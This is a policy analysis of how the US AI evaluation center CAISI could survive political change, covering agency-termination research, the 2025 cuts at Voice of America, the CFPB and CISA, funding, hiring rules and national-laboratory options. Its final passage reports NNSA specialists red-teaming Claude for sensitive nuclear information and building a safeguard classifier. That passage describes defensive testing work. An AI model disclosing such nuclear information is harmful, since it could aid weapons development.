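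In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) pointed out a gap in Moe's argument. A newly elected majority can repeal the protections too, so insulation works only where passing laws is difficult, as it is in the United States. Lewis also argued that insulated agencies last because presidents cannot easily steer them, so they tend to stay close to what the middle of Congress wants. Those views change more slowly than the presidency changes hands, which gives Congress less reason to abolish the agencies. Lewis had to assume this link because no measure of policy works across all agencies.

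Insulation also weakens democratic control. In the 1930s Senator Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate the waterways because, he said, "Transportation should be no political football." As president a decade later, he complained that federal transport policy was fragmented and unresponsive, and came to support a single transport department. Lewis's wider worry is that voters elect a president to run the executive branch, and each insulated agency leaves the president less of it to run. An administration that thinks its predecessor gave a testing center the wrong mission has a reasonable claim to change that mission. The case for insulating a center's technical findings is stronger than the case for insulating its priorities.

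### Which agencies survived from 1946 to 1997

Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that only 27 of 421 government agencies had ended. This was the best-known evidence for scholars' long-held belief that agencies almost never die. He looked only at agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so his count missed any that were created and abolished between those years.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) avoided this problem by listing the agencies created between 1946 and 1997, with their start and end dates, from the United States Government Manual, the official directory of federal bodies. Of 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997, which is 59 percent, although the article prints 62. Half of the agencies in Lewis's 2004 data lasted ten years or less.

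Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. In most cases another agency took over the work. Under this definition the AI Safety Institute survived its conversion into CAISI in June 2025, because it got a new name and mission but stayed inside NIST.

To find out what made termination more likely, Lewis estimated each agency's hazard rate, which is the chance that it ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The model gives every agency a common baseline that changes with age, then multiplies it by a factor for each characteristic:

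h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk at age t, x is 1 if the agency has the characteristic and 0 if not, and β is the strength of the effect. For agencies created by statute, β was −0.73. Since e^(−0.73) is about 0.48, their yearly risk was about half that of agencies the executive had created alone. The risk was about 1.7 times as high when the president was from a different party than the president in office at the agency's founding. It nearly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress.

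CAISI began under a Democratic president and a divided Congress, and since January 2025 it has worked under a Republican president and a Republican Congress. Multiplying the factors for these two changes gives it roughly 3.3 times the risk of a similar agency with a friendly president and a divided government. A founding statute would have lowered that to about 1.6 times. These figures are only illustrative, because Lewis left out research institutions and offices too small to appear in the manual, and CAISI resembles both.

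The 2004 article asked which protections mattered most, using 423 agencies and a model that predicts how long each one lasts.

| Protection | Share of agencies with it | Estimated effect on surviving 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Creation by statute | 42% | Chance higher by 20 to 30 percentage points |
| Exemption from normal White House budget review | 9% | About 60%, against 20% without it |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 14% | About 35%, against 25% without them |
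| Rules on party balance | 5% | More than twice as likely |

Lewis also found a very large effect for agencies that Congress had exempted from the president's former power to reorganize the government, but only one of them ended, so that estimate is unreliable. The result for fixed terms is the weakest in the table and passes only a lenient test of statistical significance. Neither fixed terms nor party balance makes an agency legally harder to abolish, so if they lengthen an agency's life, it is probably because Congress likes what agencies with these features do. Boards and commissions without these protections did not last as long as agencies with a single head.

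The effect of a protection is hard to separate from the effect of the politics behind it. Congress is more likely to establish an agency by law, and to shield its leaders, when the agency has strong supporters, who would defend it anyway. Lewis controlled for type of work (regulators lasted longer than other agencies) and for whether government was divided when the agency began, and the results held. But the data did not directly measure support from the industries and groups an agency serves, so the benefit of a statute by itself is probably smaller than the table suggests. This matters a good deal for CAISI, because few groups outside the AI policy world would notice if it closed.

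Founding statutes also change. Congress amended the Energy Department's founding statute more than 40 times between 1977 and 2013, but Lewis's model treats an agency's protections as fixed from the start.

Later research has mostly supported the emphasis on politics. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis disputed the claim that a bureau becomes safer with every year it survives. Ending an agency is costly and hard to reverse, so politicians have reason to watch it for a while first, and the risk of closure is not necessarily highest when the agency is new. In Britain between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, and agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than the others.

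*Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization* tracks every Swedish executive agency from 1960 to 2014 and argues that governments often reorganize agencies to remove the insulation that earlier governments built in. This complicates Moe's account, because insulation may attract the interference it was meant to prevent. But Sweden's government can reorganize agencies far more easily than an American president can, so the lesson applies better to a center created by department order than to one created by statute.

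All of these studies measure whether an organization exists or keeps its structure. An agency that loses nine-tenths of its staff but keeps its name, location and legal duties still counts as a survivor in Lewis's data. The Trump administration's 2025 orders sought to shrink agencies in this way, without formally abolishing them.

### How the March 2025 order worked

Trump first used the formula on February 19, 2025. The White House's *Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (2025) stated a policy of dramatically reducing the size of the government and applied it to four bodies. These were the Presidio Trust, the Inter-American Foundation, the US African Development Foundation and the US Institute of Peace, according to BillTrack50's summary of the order, *Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy*. Lewis had excluded the Institute of Peace from the data on agency survival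 because it was a quasi-official body, so the historical averages offer little guidance on its prospects.

A second order, *Continuing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (Federal Register, 2025), extended the formula to seven more agencies on March 14. They include the US Agency for Global Media, the Institute of Museum and Library Services, the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service and the Minority Business Development Agency.

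The order required officials to eliminate everything at each body that no statute required, as far as the law allowed. They then had to cut the statutory work, and the staff who did it, to the "minimum presence and function required by law." Within seven days, the head of each body had to report compliance to the White House budget office and explain which parts of the body a statute required and to what extent. The budget office would reject any funding request above that minimum, except for money needed to close a body down.

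The order directed officials to find the least that each law would permit and to stop there, though its text did not tell them to break any law. Lawyers had to read each statute as a list of minimums, so its exact wording was decisive. As in H.R. 9363, a "may" sets the minimum at zero, and a "shall" without a quantity leaves room for a token effort. Only a duty with a number, a deadline or a named recipient sets a minimum that an outsider can check. General grants of authority, which let good managers take on new problems, added nothing to the minimum.

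The Minority Business Development Agency is the closest parallel to a codified CAISI. It is also part of the Commerce Department, and it existed by executive action from 1969 until Congress established it by statute in 2021. Less than four years later, it was on the administration's list of agencies to cut. The statute did not prevent this, but it did require the department to keep some part of the agency.

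### Voice of America

The US Agency for Global Media oversees Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, whose editorial independence Congress protects by law. The agency acted within a day of the March order. It put 1,042 employees on administrative leave, suspended Voice of America's broadcasts and fired contractors. Voice of America had been broadcasting in 49 languages before that weekend, according to the *Timeline of the VOA shutdown* by Save VOA, a site that campaigns for the broadcaster's restoration.

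Employees sued, as did the director, Michael Abramowitz, and a group of journalists. A year later, in March 2026, Judge Royce Lamberth ordered the agency to undo the reductions. The ruling shows that staff can enforce statutory duties in court, but it did not restore the broadcaster to what it had been. In mid-September, Lamberth asked the government's lawyers, "Why have you refused to tell me what happened to the agency?" Days later he ordered the agency to document its authority to run Voice of America at such reduced levels, and to show how much it had spent of the $653 million Congress had appropriated for 2026.

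The State Department's inspector general reported on September 25 that the agency had disregarded basic laws in making the cuts and had damaged its ability to perform functions that Congress required. Voice of America's main website resumed on October 5, after nearly 19 months. The broadcaster was then working in eight languages, none of them English. A week later the government argued that parts of the lawsuits were moot because the agency had changed its policies since the shutdown. If the court agrees, the plaintiffs could lose those claims while 41 language services remain closed.

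Voice of America director Abramowitz won a separate case. On November 10 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a ruling that officials had no authority to remove him in 2025 without the approval of an independent, bipartisan board (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules*, 2026). The committee had filed briefs supporting the broadcasters. Katz (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director*, and Owen (2026), in *Voice of America director was fired illegally by former head Kari Lake*, attribute the attempted firing to Lake, who had left the agency by the time of the ruling. The specific rule on removal worked better than the general guarantee of independence because a judge needed to establish only whether the board had approved,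 though the case still took more than a year.

The law preserved Voice of America's existence, its director's claim to the job and its employees' ability to sue, but it did not keep the broadcaster on the air and could not stop audiences in the 41 other languages from going elsewhere during the litigation.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces consumer law against banks and lenders, was not on either list. The administration still tried to shrink it in much the same way, at one point trying to cut up to 90 percent of its employees. A district judge temporarily barred mass terminations in March 2025. After more defeats, the Justice Department submitted a smaller plan in March 2026, and on June 19 the appeals court in Washington refused to let the administration carry it out immediately.

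That plan would have cut about two-thirds of the workforce, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* puts the cut at about half of the bureau's remaining staff. Both figures could be right if Reuters counted from the original workforce and Law360 from the smaller one left by 2026. In that case, roughly a quarter to a third of the staff had already gone while the courts were still blocking mass layoffs.

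Berry (2026), in *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, reported in July that the bureau and its union had then agreed to put the layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director, and that a judge had ratified the agreement. The president and the Senate can therefore end this protection by filling the post. Judges have also rejected the administration's attempt to halt the bureau's funding, most recently in September 2026 (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

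The bureau has done better in court than Voice of America in one important respect, because its union obtained an order before most of the planned dismissals happened, whereas Voice of America's staff were already at home when they sued. An early injunction can spare an agency from having to reassemble its workforce after a later judgment. Even so, the bureau's employees have spent more than a year and a half unsure whether they will keep their jobs, and a favorable ruling does not prevent skilled lawyers and economists from leaving.

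### CISA

CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, shows that an administration can remove much of an agency's staff without trying to abolish it. CISA has had a founding statute since 2018, and neither order named it. Its legal position never changed, but the Brennan Center reports that its workforce fell by a third and that nearly all its senior career officials were forced out.

The statute lists CISA's functions but does not specify how many people must perform them. The functions are broad enough that a smaller agency can claim to perform all of them, just less often or less well, so a court has little to measure compliance against. A dismissed official can challenge the dismissal, but that protects only one job, and an official who accepts an offer to leave has no dismissal to challenge. The career managers who left also took much of the knowledge of how the agency's programs and outside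 relationships worked, and a court cannot restore that knowledge.

### What this means for a center of CAISI's size

If the administration applied the March 2025 formula to CAISI as it stands, the seven-day report would be short because no statute backs the center. All of CAISI would fall into the category that officials must eliminate. Withholding its appropriation would raise a separate dispute.

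H.R. 9363 would add protection, but only for the minimum staff needed to perform the duties in the bill, which could plausibly be a handful of people.

The problem is worse for a center with a small staff. Suppose the center had 40 employees in six teams. A cut of one-third, as at CISA, would leave 27. The two-thirds cut planned for the consumer bureau would leave 13, or about two people per team, and a 90 percent cut would leave four, so at least two teams would have nobody. The consumer bureau could still bring cases after losing a third of its lawyers, but a center with two biosecurity specialists can lose all its capacity to test for biological risks if both resign, even without an announced cut.

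A long shutdown would also hurt the center more than it would hurt a broadcaster. Voice of America's employees waited about a year for an order reversing the shutdown, and the main website came back seven months after that. A broadcaster can resume in the same languages with much the same equipment, but a testing center that stopped for a year would find that its old tests no longer fit the current models. Many of its engineers would probably have left for AI companies, and a court order to reinstate them would help little if they did not want to come back.

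It is also unclear who would sue. A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the court can remedy. Voice of America had more than a thousand employees on leave, a director with a statutory claim to the job, and journalists and listeners with free speech arguments. The consumer bureau had a union. CAISI's dismissed staff could probably sue over their own jobs, but there would be few of them, and H.R. 9363 doesn't protect the director from removal. The public would lose most if testing stopped, but such a general loss rarely gives anyone standing. AI companies would have a more specific interest, but they are unlikely to sue for more testing of their own models.

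A statute would protect the center better if it set minimums that a judge could check. Congress could require a minimum number of evaluations each year or a minimum number of technical staff, so the department could not claim that one test and three employees satisfied the law. But the tradeoff Moe described applies here too. A law requiring 20 jailbreak tests a year would keep staff running them after jailbreaks stopped being the main danger, and a director under pressure could meet the quota with easy tests.

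A duty tied to the models would stay relevant longer. Congress could require the center to evaluate every frontier model it receives under a testing agreement within a set number of days, and let its scientists choose the tests. The workload would then grow with the industry, and a department that cut the staff to four would soon miss a deadline. The duty would shrink if companies stopped signing agreements, so it would also need to cover leading open-weight models.

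## Funding and hiring rules that outlast an administration

A duty to evaluate every frontier model would mean little if the center responsible could not pay for testers and computing. CAISI's budget is very small, but it stayed the same through the change of president in 2025. The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its staff are much less secure than its funding and harder to replace.

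### From authorization to cash

Congress has to appropriate CAISI's money, and the executive branch then has to release it. The center has operated without an authorization, but one that set a funding level would help, because supporters could cite that figure when the appropriations committees decide the yearly amount.

H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million in an amendment he later withdrew, Roll Call reported. The committee's chairman also favored an increase, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources."

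| Source of the figure | Annual amount for CAISI | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriations, fiscal 2024–2026 | $10 million | Supplies cash |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million, fiscal 2027–2032 | Would permit appropriations |
| President's fiscal 2027 request | $27 million | None until Congress acts |
| Obernolte's amendment | $100 million | None, since he withdrew it |
| Great American draft | $100 million, fiscal 2027–2029 | Would permit appropriations |

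The draft's figure comes from FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Britain already spends roughly that much. The Associated Press story on ABC News put CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. In *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Sen. Young's office, a software trade association claimed that the British institute has ten times the staff and funding. Even at the lower ratio, Britain's budget is about four times what H.R. 9363 would allow.

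An appropriation provides the money, often late. Trump signed the fiscal 2026 law covering the Commerce Department on January 23, 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026), nearly four months after the fiscal year began. The explanatory statement accompanying the law directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million of NIST's AI money to CAISI, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. Because the statement sets no minimum for CAISI, a commerce secretary could have followed it by spending $2 million on the center and $53 million on other AI research at NIST.

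Explanatory statements also bind agencies less firmly than statutes do. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court refused to review the Indian Health Service's decision to end a program for disabled children that it had been paying for out of a lump sum. Agencies usually follow the statements anyway, because the same committees write the next year's bill. But Congress can put a minimum into the law itself. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related* (2026) would provide "not less than $16,400,000" for the Commerce Department's trade enforcement against China. A similar sentence for CAISI would probably do more for its budget than a larger authorization.

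The executive branch can then delay the money. According to a NIST chart, after the president signs, NIST drafts a spending plan, the Commerce Department and the White House budget office review it, and Congress approves it before the funds arrive. On June 16, 2026, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) still showed the fiscal 2026 plan as under executive branch review, the same entry Gates and Szakal had shown in March. That entry is on a timeline and may mark only when the review was due to begin. If it was current, NIST had less than four months of the fiscal year left and no approved plan, and few managers would recruit expensive engineers on that basis.

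The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, has had worse funding trouble. At a July hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in held-up grants, and he claimed not to know the details, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. Two Democrats, Lofgren and Whitesides, later complained that $300 million (thirty times CAISI's annual allocation) had been moved out of the foundation's mathematics and physical sciences programs to pay for a program led by Kratsios's office.

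Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel funds must ask Congress. The president may withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress decides, and must release it if Congress does not agree. In late August 2025, Trump sent such a request for about $4.9 billion in foreign aid, so close to the end of the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days ended. The Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding it while lawsuits continued.

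Senators have responded mostly by using their fiscal 2027 bills to add or strengthen requirements to report spending plans and notify Congress of changes, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The rules for health and education agencies show why it helps to name a dollar amount. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* treats any item with its own dollar figure, in the law or the accompanying reports, as a separate program for budget purposes. Each agency must also file an operating plan within 45 days, and later transfers are judged against that plan. A named amount for CAISI would not stop a determined administration from moving the money, but it would make the transfer harder to hide.

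### Where fiscal 2027 stands

The administration's April 2026 budget request would raise CAISI's budget by about $16 million, to $27 million, while cutting NIST, the agency that houses it, from $1,847 million to $854 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The request would also fund 34 new AI posts. Most of NIST's cut comes from dropping one-time projects that Congress added in 2026 and ending a manufacturing program. Excluding the one-time projects, the research account that funds CAISI would still shrink by about 14 percent. Some of that cut would affect CAISI because it relies on NIST's laboratories, lawyers and contracting staff.

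About $5 million of the requested increase was for the "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models." Two months after the request, administration officials told the center to stop publishing its reviews. A president's budget can therefore propose more money for a testing center while the president's staff restrict its most visible work.

The House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal 2027 spending bill in May by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill that would write CAISI into law won its own committee's unanimous approval a few weeks later, so agreement on the center's existence does not extend to the bill that funds it. The House version would give NIST about $1 billion, a cut of $160 million according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice,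 Science, and Related* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its version until November 12, and its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms.

No full-year bill had passed by the end of November. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that a stopgap law was funding agencies at existing levels until December 11, and that Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate committee, expected another lasting until February or March. The White House has suggested March 31. On that schedule, CAISI would spend half of fiscal 2027 at the 2026 rate, without the requested increase. *Lame-Duck Congress Faces a Shutdown Deadline* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) says Democrats would probably prefer to settle the full-year deal after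 they take control of both chambers in January. If Congress misses the December deadline, agencies will have their third funding lapse of 2026.

### Money that lasts longer than a year

An appropriation normally expires when the fiscal year ends on September 30, unless Congress specifies a longer period. The Senate's Commerce bill would give the Minority Business Development Agency $50 million for one year and the statistical agencies $119.5 million to spend by September 2028. The export control bureau could keep $94 million of its budget "until expended," meaning with no deadline.

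CAISI already seems to have the non-expiring funding that proposals to insulate testing often recommend. Congress usually makes NIST's main research account available until expended. A late spending plan therefore slows the center's work but does not cause its funds to expire, and a request in late August to cancel money could not hold up the funds until they expired, as the foreign aid request did. This protects the center's money, but it did not prevent the dismissal of the center's director or the halt on publishing.

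Public broadcasting shows the limits of advance funding. Since the 1970s Congress had funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead, so that politicians unhappy with a program could not quickly punish the broadcasters. In July 2025 a Republican Congress, at Trump's request, took back the $1.1 billion it had approved for the next two years, and the corporation wound itself down. Advance funding had protected it from a president acting alone and from a single bad budget season, but not from a president whose party controlled Congress. A large unspent balance is also easy for such a majority to cancel.

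CAISI's best use of long-lived money would be a modest reserve covering six months of salaries and computing. The reserve would let the center keep testing through a funding lapse or a slow review and would be too small to attract much attention. At current funding, though, building a $5 million reserve would take half a year's budget.

### Fees from the companies being tested

The Food and Drug Administration is the usual model for industry funding. Since 1992, drug companies have paid it a fee with each major application, now more than $4 million, and yearly fees for approved products. In return, the agency commits to review deadlines. The fees cover most of the cost of reviewing drugs and allowed the agency to hire many more reviewers than Congress had been willing to fund.

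The drug regulator still depends on Congress despite the fees. It can spend them only as far as the annual appropriations law allows, and it can collect them only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a set floor. The floor stops Congress from using the fees as an excuse to withdraw its own funding. Congress must also renew the program every five years, after the agency negotiates the renewal with the industry. The current authorization expires in September 2027.

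Fee-funded agencies still lost people in 2025. The health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, saying it would spare the reviewers. In February the FDA had also dismissed recent hires who reviewed medical devices, then asked many of them to return after device makers complained. Fee funding did not legally require the secretary to keep anyone, but it gave the FDA paying customers who noticed when reviewers disappeared, whereas CAISI has no paying customers.

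Companies can also gain influence over the work they pay for. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA officials disputed the data, and the deadlines, rather than the payments, may have caused any problems. But the industry had negotiated those deadlines in exchange for paying fees.

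Drug makers pay application fees because they cannot sell a new drug without approval. An AI developer can release a model without involving CAISI, and H.R. 9363 would keep it that way. Charging for voluntary testing would give companies a reason to skip it. Fees would work only if Congress required testing or charged developers whether or not they cooperated, perhaps through a levy on every company that trains models above a certain size.

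Even a compulsory levy would depend on a few companies. If the five known to have testing agreements (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) shared a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million. They could easily afford it, but a legal challenge or a merger involving one of them could remove a fifth of the center's income. The drug regulator collects fees from many more companies.

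For a fee on AI companies to fund testing, Congress would also have to let the center keep the money. Federal law normally requires agencies to send the money they collect to the Treasury, but the Senate's Commerce bill makes an explicit exception that lets the department's trade promotion agency keep $12 million in fees.

### Gifts and a NIST foundation

Several federal science agencies have a companion foundation, a nonprofit chartered by Congress that can accept donations and spend them under looser rules than the agency's own. A bill introduced in 2025 would create one for NIST, called the Foundation for Standards and Metrology. Such a foundation could buy computing time, fund visiting fellows or finance shared test data without waiting for a spending plan. Because it would be outside the executive branch, it could continue this funding even if a secretary lost interest.

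Donors bring their own interests. The foundation that supports the National Institutes of Health (NIH) arranged for alcohol companies to fund most of a $100 million trial on the health effects of moderate drinking. The NIH canceled the trial in 2018 after an internal review found that NIH staff had sought the industry's money and that the design favored a result the industry would like. If OpenAI or Anthropic paid for a study of how dangerous its own models are, the study would raise the same doubt, even if it were sound.

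Charities without a stake in AI companies would be better donors, but they might be slow to fund a program that an administration could redirect, and they tend to make grants for only a few years at a time. S. 3952 would also require fellows and contractors who are not federal employees to certify that they will not perform functions reserved for government, and would have inspectors general report every year on who pays them. A fellow could build a test environment but probably could not decide whether the government should treat a model as dangerous. These rules are sensible safeguards, and they also mean that donations could not replace the center's permanent staff.

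### Depending on Congress or on industry

Congress has been the more reliable source of funding so far. It gave CAISI the same $10 million under Biden and Trump, while the executive branch changed the center's name, mission and leadership. But Congress has provided too little money, and its appropriations calendar makes planning difficult. Industry could provide more, but the center mainly produces reports, some of which are unfavorable to the companies that would be funding it.

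The best arrangement for now is an appropriation with a minimum set in law and no deadline for spending the money. Companies can help by lobbying Congress for the center's funding rather than providing it themselves. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, the Associated Press reported. If lawmakers eventually make testing compulsory, a levy would make sense, provided they set a minimum for public funding, as the drug law does, and give the companies no part in choosing the tests. Gifts are best kept for tools and fellowships that the center could lose without stopping its evaluations.

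### Who can be dismissed, and when

A larger budget would not protect the staff it paid for from dismissal. Most federal workers are in the competitive service, hired through open competition under common rules. Agencies may fill excepted service jobs by other routes, which are often faster and suit specialists. Employees in both services can eventually gain strong protection. An agency must normally give an established employee 30 days' written notice of removal, with reasons, and allow a reply. The employee can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

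New federal employees usually wait one year for full job protections in the competitive service, and two years in the excepted service if they are not veterans. The AI Safety Institute was only about 14 months old when Trump returned to office, so anyone it had recruited from outside government was almost certainly still in a trial period or had barely finished one. In February 2025 the administration dismissed thousands of probationary employees across the government. A federal judge later ruled that the Office of Personnel Management had ordered the firings unlawfully, but did not order agencies to rehire the workers.

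New employees used to become permanent after their trial period unless their agency acted to remove them. Under an April 2025 executive order, their jobs end with the trial period unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them serves the public interest. This is a particular danger for a center whose acting director already runs a larger agency, because a missed certification now ends a job.

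Congress could shorten the trial period for technical staff, but that would make bad hires harder to correct. A better rule would require a written, job-related reason for dismissal during the trial period. Managers could still remove poor performers, but mass firings by form letter would be unlawful.

Term appointments, which typically last more than one year and up to four, are another option. They fit the organization Kratsios described to the House committee, which recruits talented people for "tours of duty." Engineers may accept a public salary for three years but not for a career, and the center would get people with recent experience of frontier models. With three-year terms and evenly spread start dates, however, about a third of the staff would leave every year. If a hiring pause like the current one lasted a year, the center would shrink by about a third without firing anyone.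 A mixture would be safer, with permanent employees maintaining the test systems and running the partnerships while visiting specialists rotate through.

Reclassification can remove the job protections of permanent staff. Trump's January 2025 order revived a plan from the end of his first term, now called Schedule Policy/Career, and the personnel office completed the rule for it in February 2026. It covers career posts that the government considers policy-making or policy-influencing, which the office put at roughly 50,000. Employees whose posts move into the category are still supposed to be hired on merit, but they lose the rights to advance notice of dismissal, to reply and to appeal, which makes them about as easy to dismiss as political appointees. A scientist who writes hijacking tests should not fall into the category, but a team leader who briefs the White House on whether a Chinese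 model is dangerous might. The argument for reclassifying the center's senior staff grows stronger as the center gets better at informing policy. Congress could prevent this with a sentence excluding the center's technical posts from any such category.

### Special pay and its limits

Ordinary federal salaries top out at just under $200,000. Congress already lets NIST exceed that limit for "critical technical experts," and H.R. 9363 would create a separate exception for the center. The secretary could hire up to 15 such experts without following the usual rules on appointment and classification, and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary, about $292,000 in 2026. Obernolte proposed removing the cap of 15 but withdrew that amendment too. The secretary, not the center's director, would hold this power, and it would expire with the rest of the section after five years. The Great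 American draft would also let the center pay experts above the normal limits, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

S. 3952, a U.S. Senate bill, takes a simpler course by extending NIST's existing authority to hire experts. It would raise the cap from 15 experts to 30 and move the expiration date to December 30, 2035. The existing authority dates from the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and lasts five years, so it will lapse in August 2027 if Congress does nothing. The extended authority would survive two presidential elections, and because it belongs to NIST as a whole, it would also survive a renaming or reorganization of CAISI. However, CAISI would have to compete for the 30 places with NIST's work on quantum computing and other fields.

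The pay still falls far short of what frontier AI companies offer. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that stock compensation at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee, roughly five times the highest salary CAISI could pay an expert. A few very large stock grants raise that average, and some people will take a big pay cut for work they care about. But federal conflict-of-interest law generally bars government employees from working on matters that affect companies whose stock they own, so a researcher leaving a lab for CAISI may have to give up shares as well as salary.

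CAISI could also make little use of the higher caps at its present budget. Fifteen experts at the top rate would cost about $4.4 million a year before benefits, more than two-fifths of its $10 million. Thirty would cost $8.8 million and leave just over $1 million for everyone else, computing and the two offices.

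## Housing AI evaluation in national laboratories and federally funded research centers

The federal salary limits that hold CAISI back do not apply to government contractors' employees. Several proposals would therefore put AI evaluation in a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a research body that a contractor runs under a long-term agreement with a federal agency. The best-known examples are the Energy Department's national laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, and some of them already test AI models. Supporters also expect an FFRDC to be more stable than an office in the Commerce Department, because many have kept the same contractor for decades. In 2025 and 2026 the arrangement shielded laboratory scientists from the mass firings of civil servants, but it gave much less protection against lost contracts, budget cuts and new instructions from the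 sponsoring agency.

### How an FFRDC works

The government set up the first federally funded research centers during the Second World War, when it needed scientists faster than the civil service could hire them. Twelve agencies now sponsor 41 centers, which did more than $31 billion of federally funded research in fiscal 2024, according to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a report for Congress (Gallo 2026). The Energy Department sponsors 16 and the Defense Department 10. NIST sponsors one, a cybersecurity center that the nonprofit MITRE runs for about $24 million a year.

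The sponsoring agency pays for the work, sets the mission and usually owns the buildings. The contractor, which may be a university, a nonprofit or a company, manages the center and employs its staff. At Los Alamos the contractor is Triad National Security, a partnership of the research nonprofit Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California. A physicist there uses federal equipment on federal land but is a Triad employee.

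The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Sponsoring agreements* requires a written agreement between the sponsor and the center that covers, among other terms, the center's mission, how the parties would wind it down, and whether it may work for anyone else. An agreement lasts up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it for up to five more at a time. Before each renewal, the sponsor reviews whether it still needs the center, whether someone else could do the work, and whether the center has stayed objective and efficient. The head of the sponsoring agency decides whether to renew, according to the regulation's *Reviewing FFRDC’s* (2026). A sponsor that wants to withdraw must first give other agencies that use the center a chance to take it over. If none does, the sponsor must phase it out.

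FFRDCs can see government and company data that ordinary contractors cannot, including trade secrets. In return, they must avoid conflicts of interest and may not compete with private firms for federal contracts. MITRE's *FFRDCs* (2025), a primer from a company that operates several of them, notes that operators may still compete for the right to run an FFRDC. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* allows a center to work for agencies other than its sponsor only when the private sector cannot supply the work. CAISI could probably pay Livermore to test a model's knowledge of nerve agents without objection, since few private firms could do it, but a private evaluator would have grounds to complain if CAISI paid Livermore to run an ordinary coding benchmark.

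Most federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not cover contractors' employees. The government limits how much of any one person's pay it will reimburse, but the 2025 limit was about $670,000, more than double the most that H.R. 9363 would let CAISI pay an expert.

Supporters expect this arrangement to survive elections mainly because a new president has few people to replace. The contractor hires the staff, and Schedule Policy/Career and the new rules on trial periods apply only to civil servants. The agreements last five years, so they do not follow the electoral calendar. Large laboratories also employ thousands of people in states such as New Mexico and Tennessee, whose senators defend them whichever party holds the White House. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964, under eleven presidents.

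### What the laboratories already test

The case for housing AI evaluation in national laboratories is clearest for nuclear weapons. Federal law keeps weapon design information secret, so an AI company may not hold the answers it would need to write a full test of whether its model gives dangerous nuclear help. The Department of Energy leads this testing for the whole government, according to its web page *AI*. It works through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), its agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal and oversees Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia.

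Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that by November 2024 the NNSA's specialists were trying to get Anthropic's model Claude to reveal sensitive nuclear information. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a tool, built with the NNSA and the national laboratories, that flags conversations about nuclear weapons that may be dangerous (Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*). Because the NNSA could not share classified facts and Anthropic did not want to share users' conversations, the NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that it could safely share, and Anthropic used it to generate artificial conversations for building and testing the tool. Anthropic reported that the tool sorted dangerous conversations from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in early tests. Artificial conversations are tidier than real ones, so the tool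 may well do worse in actual use.

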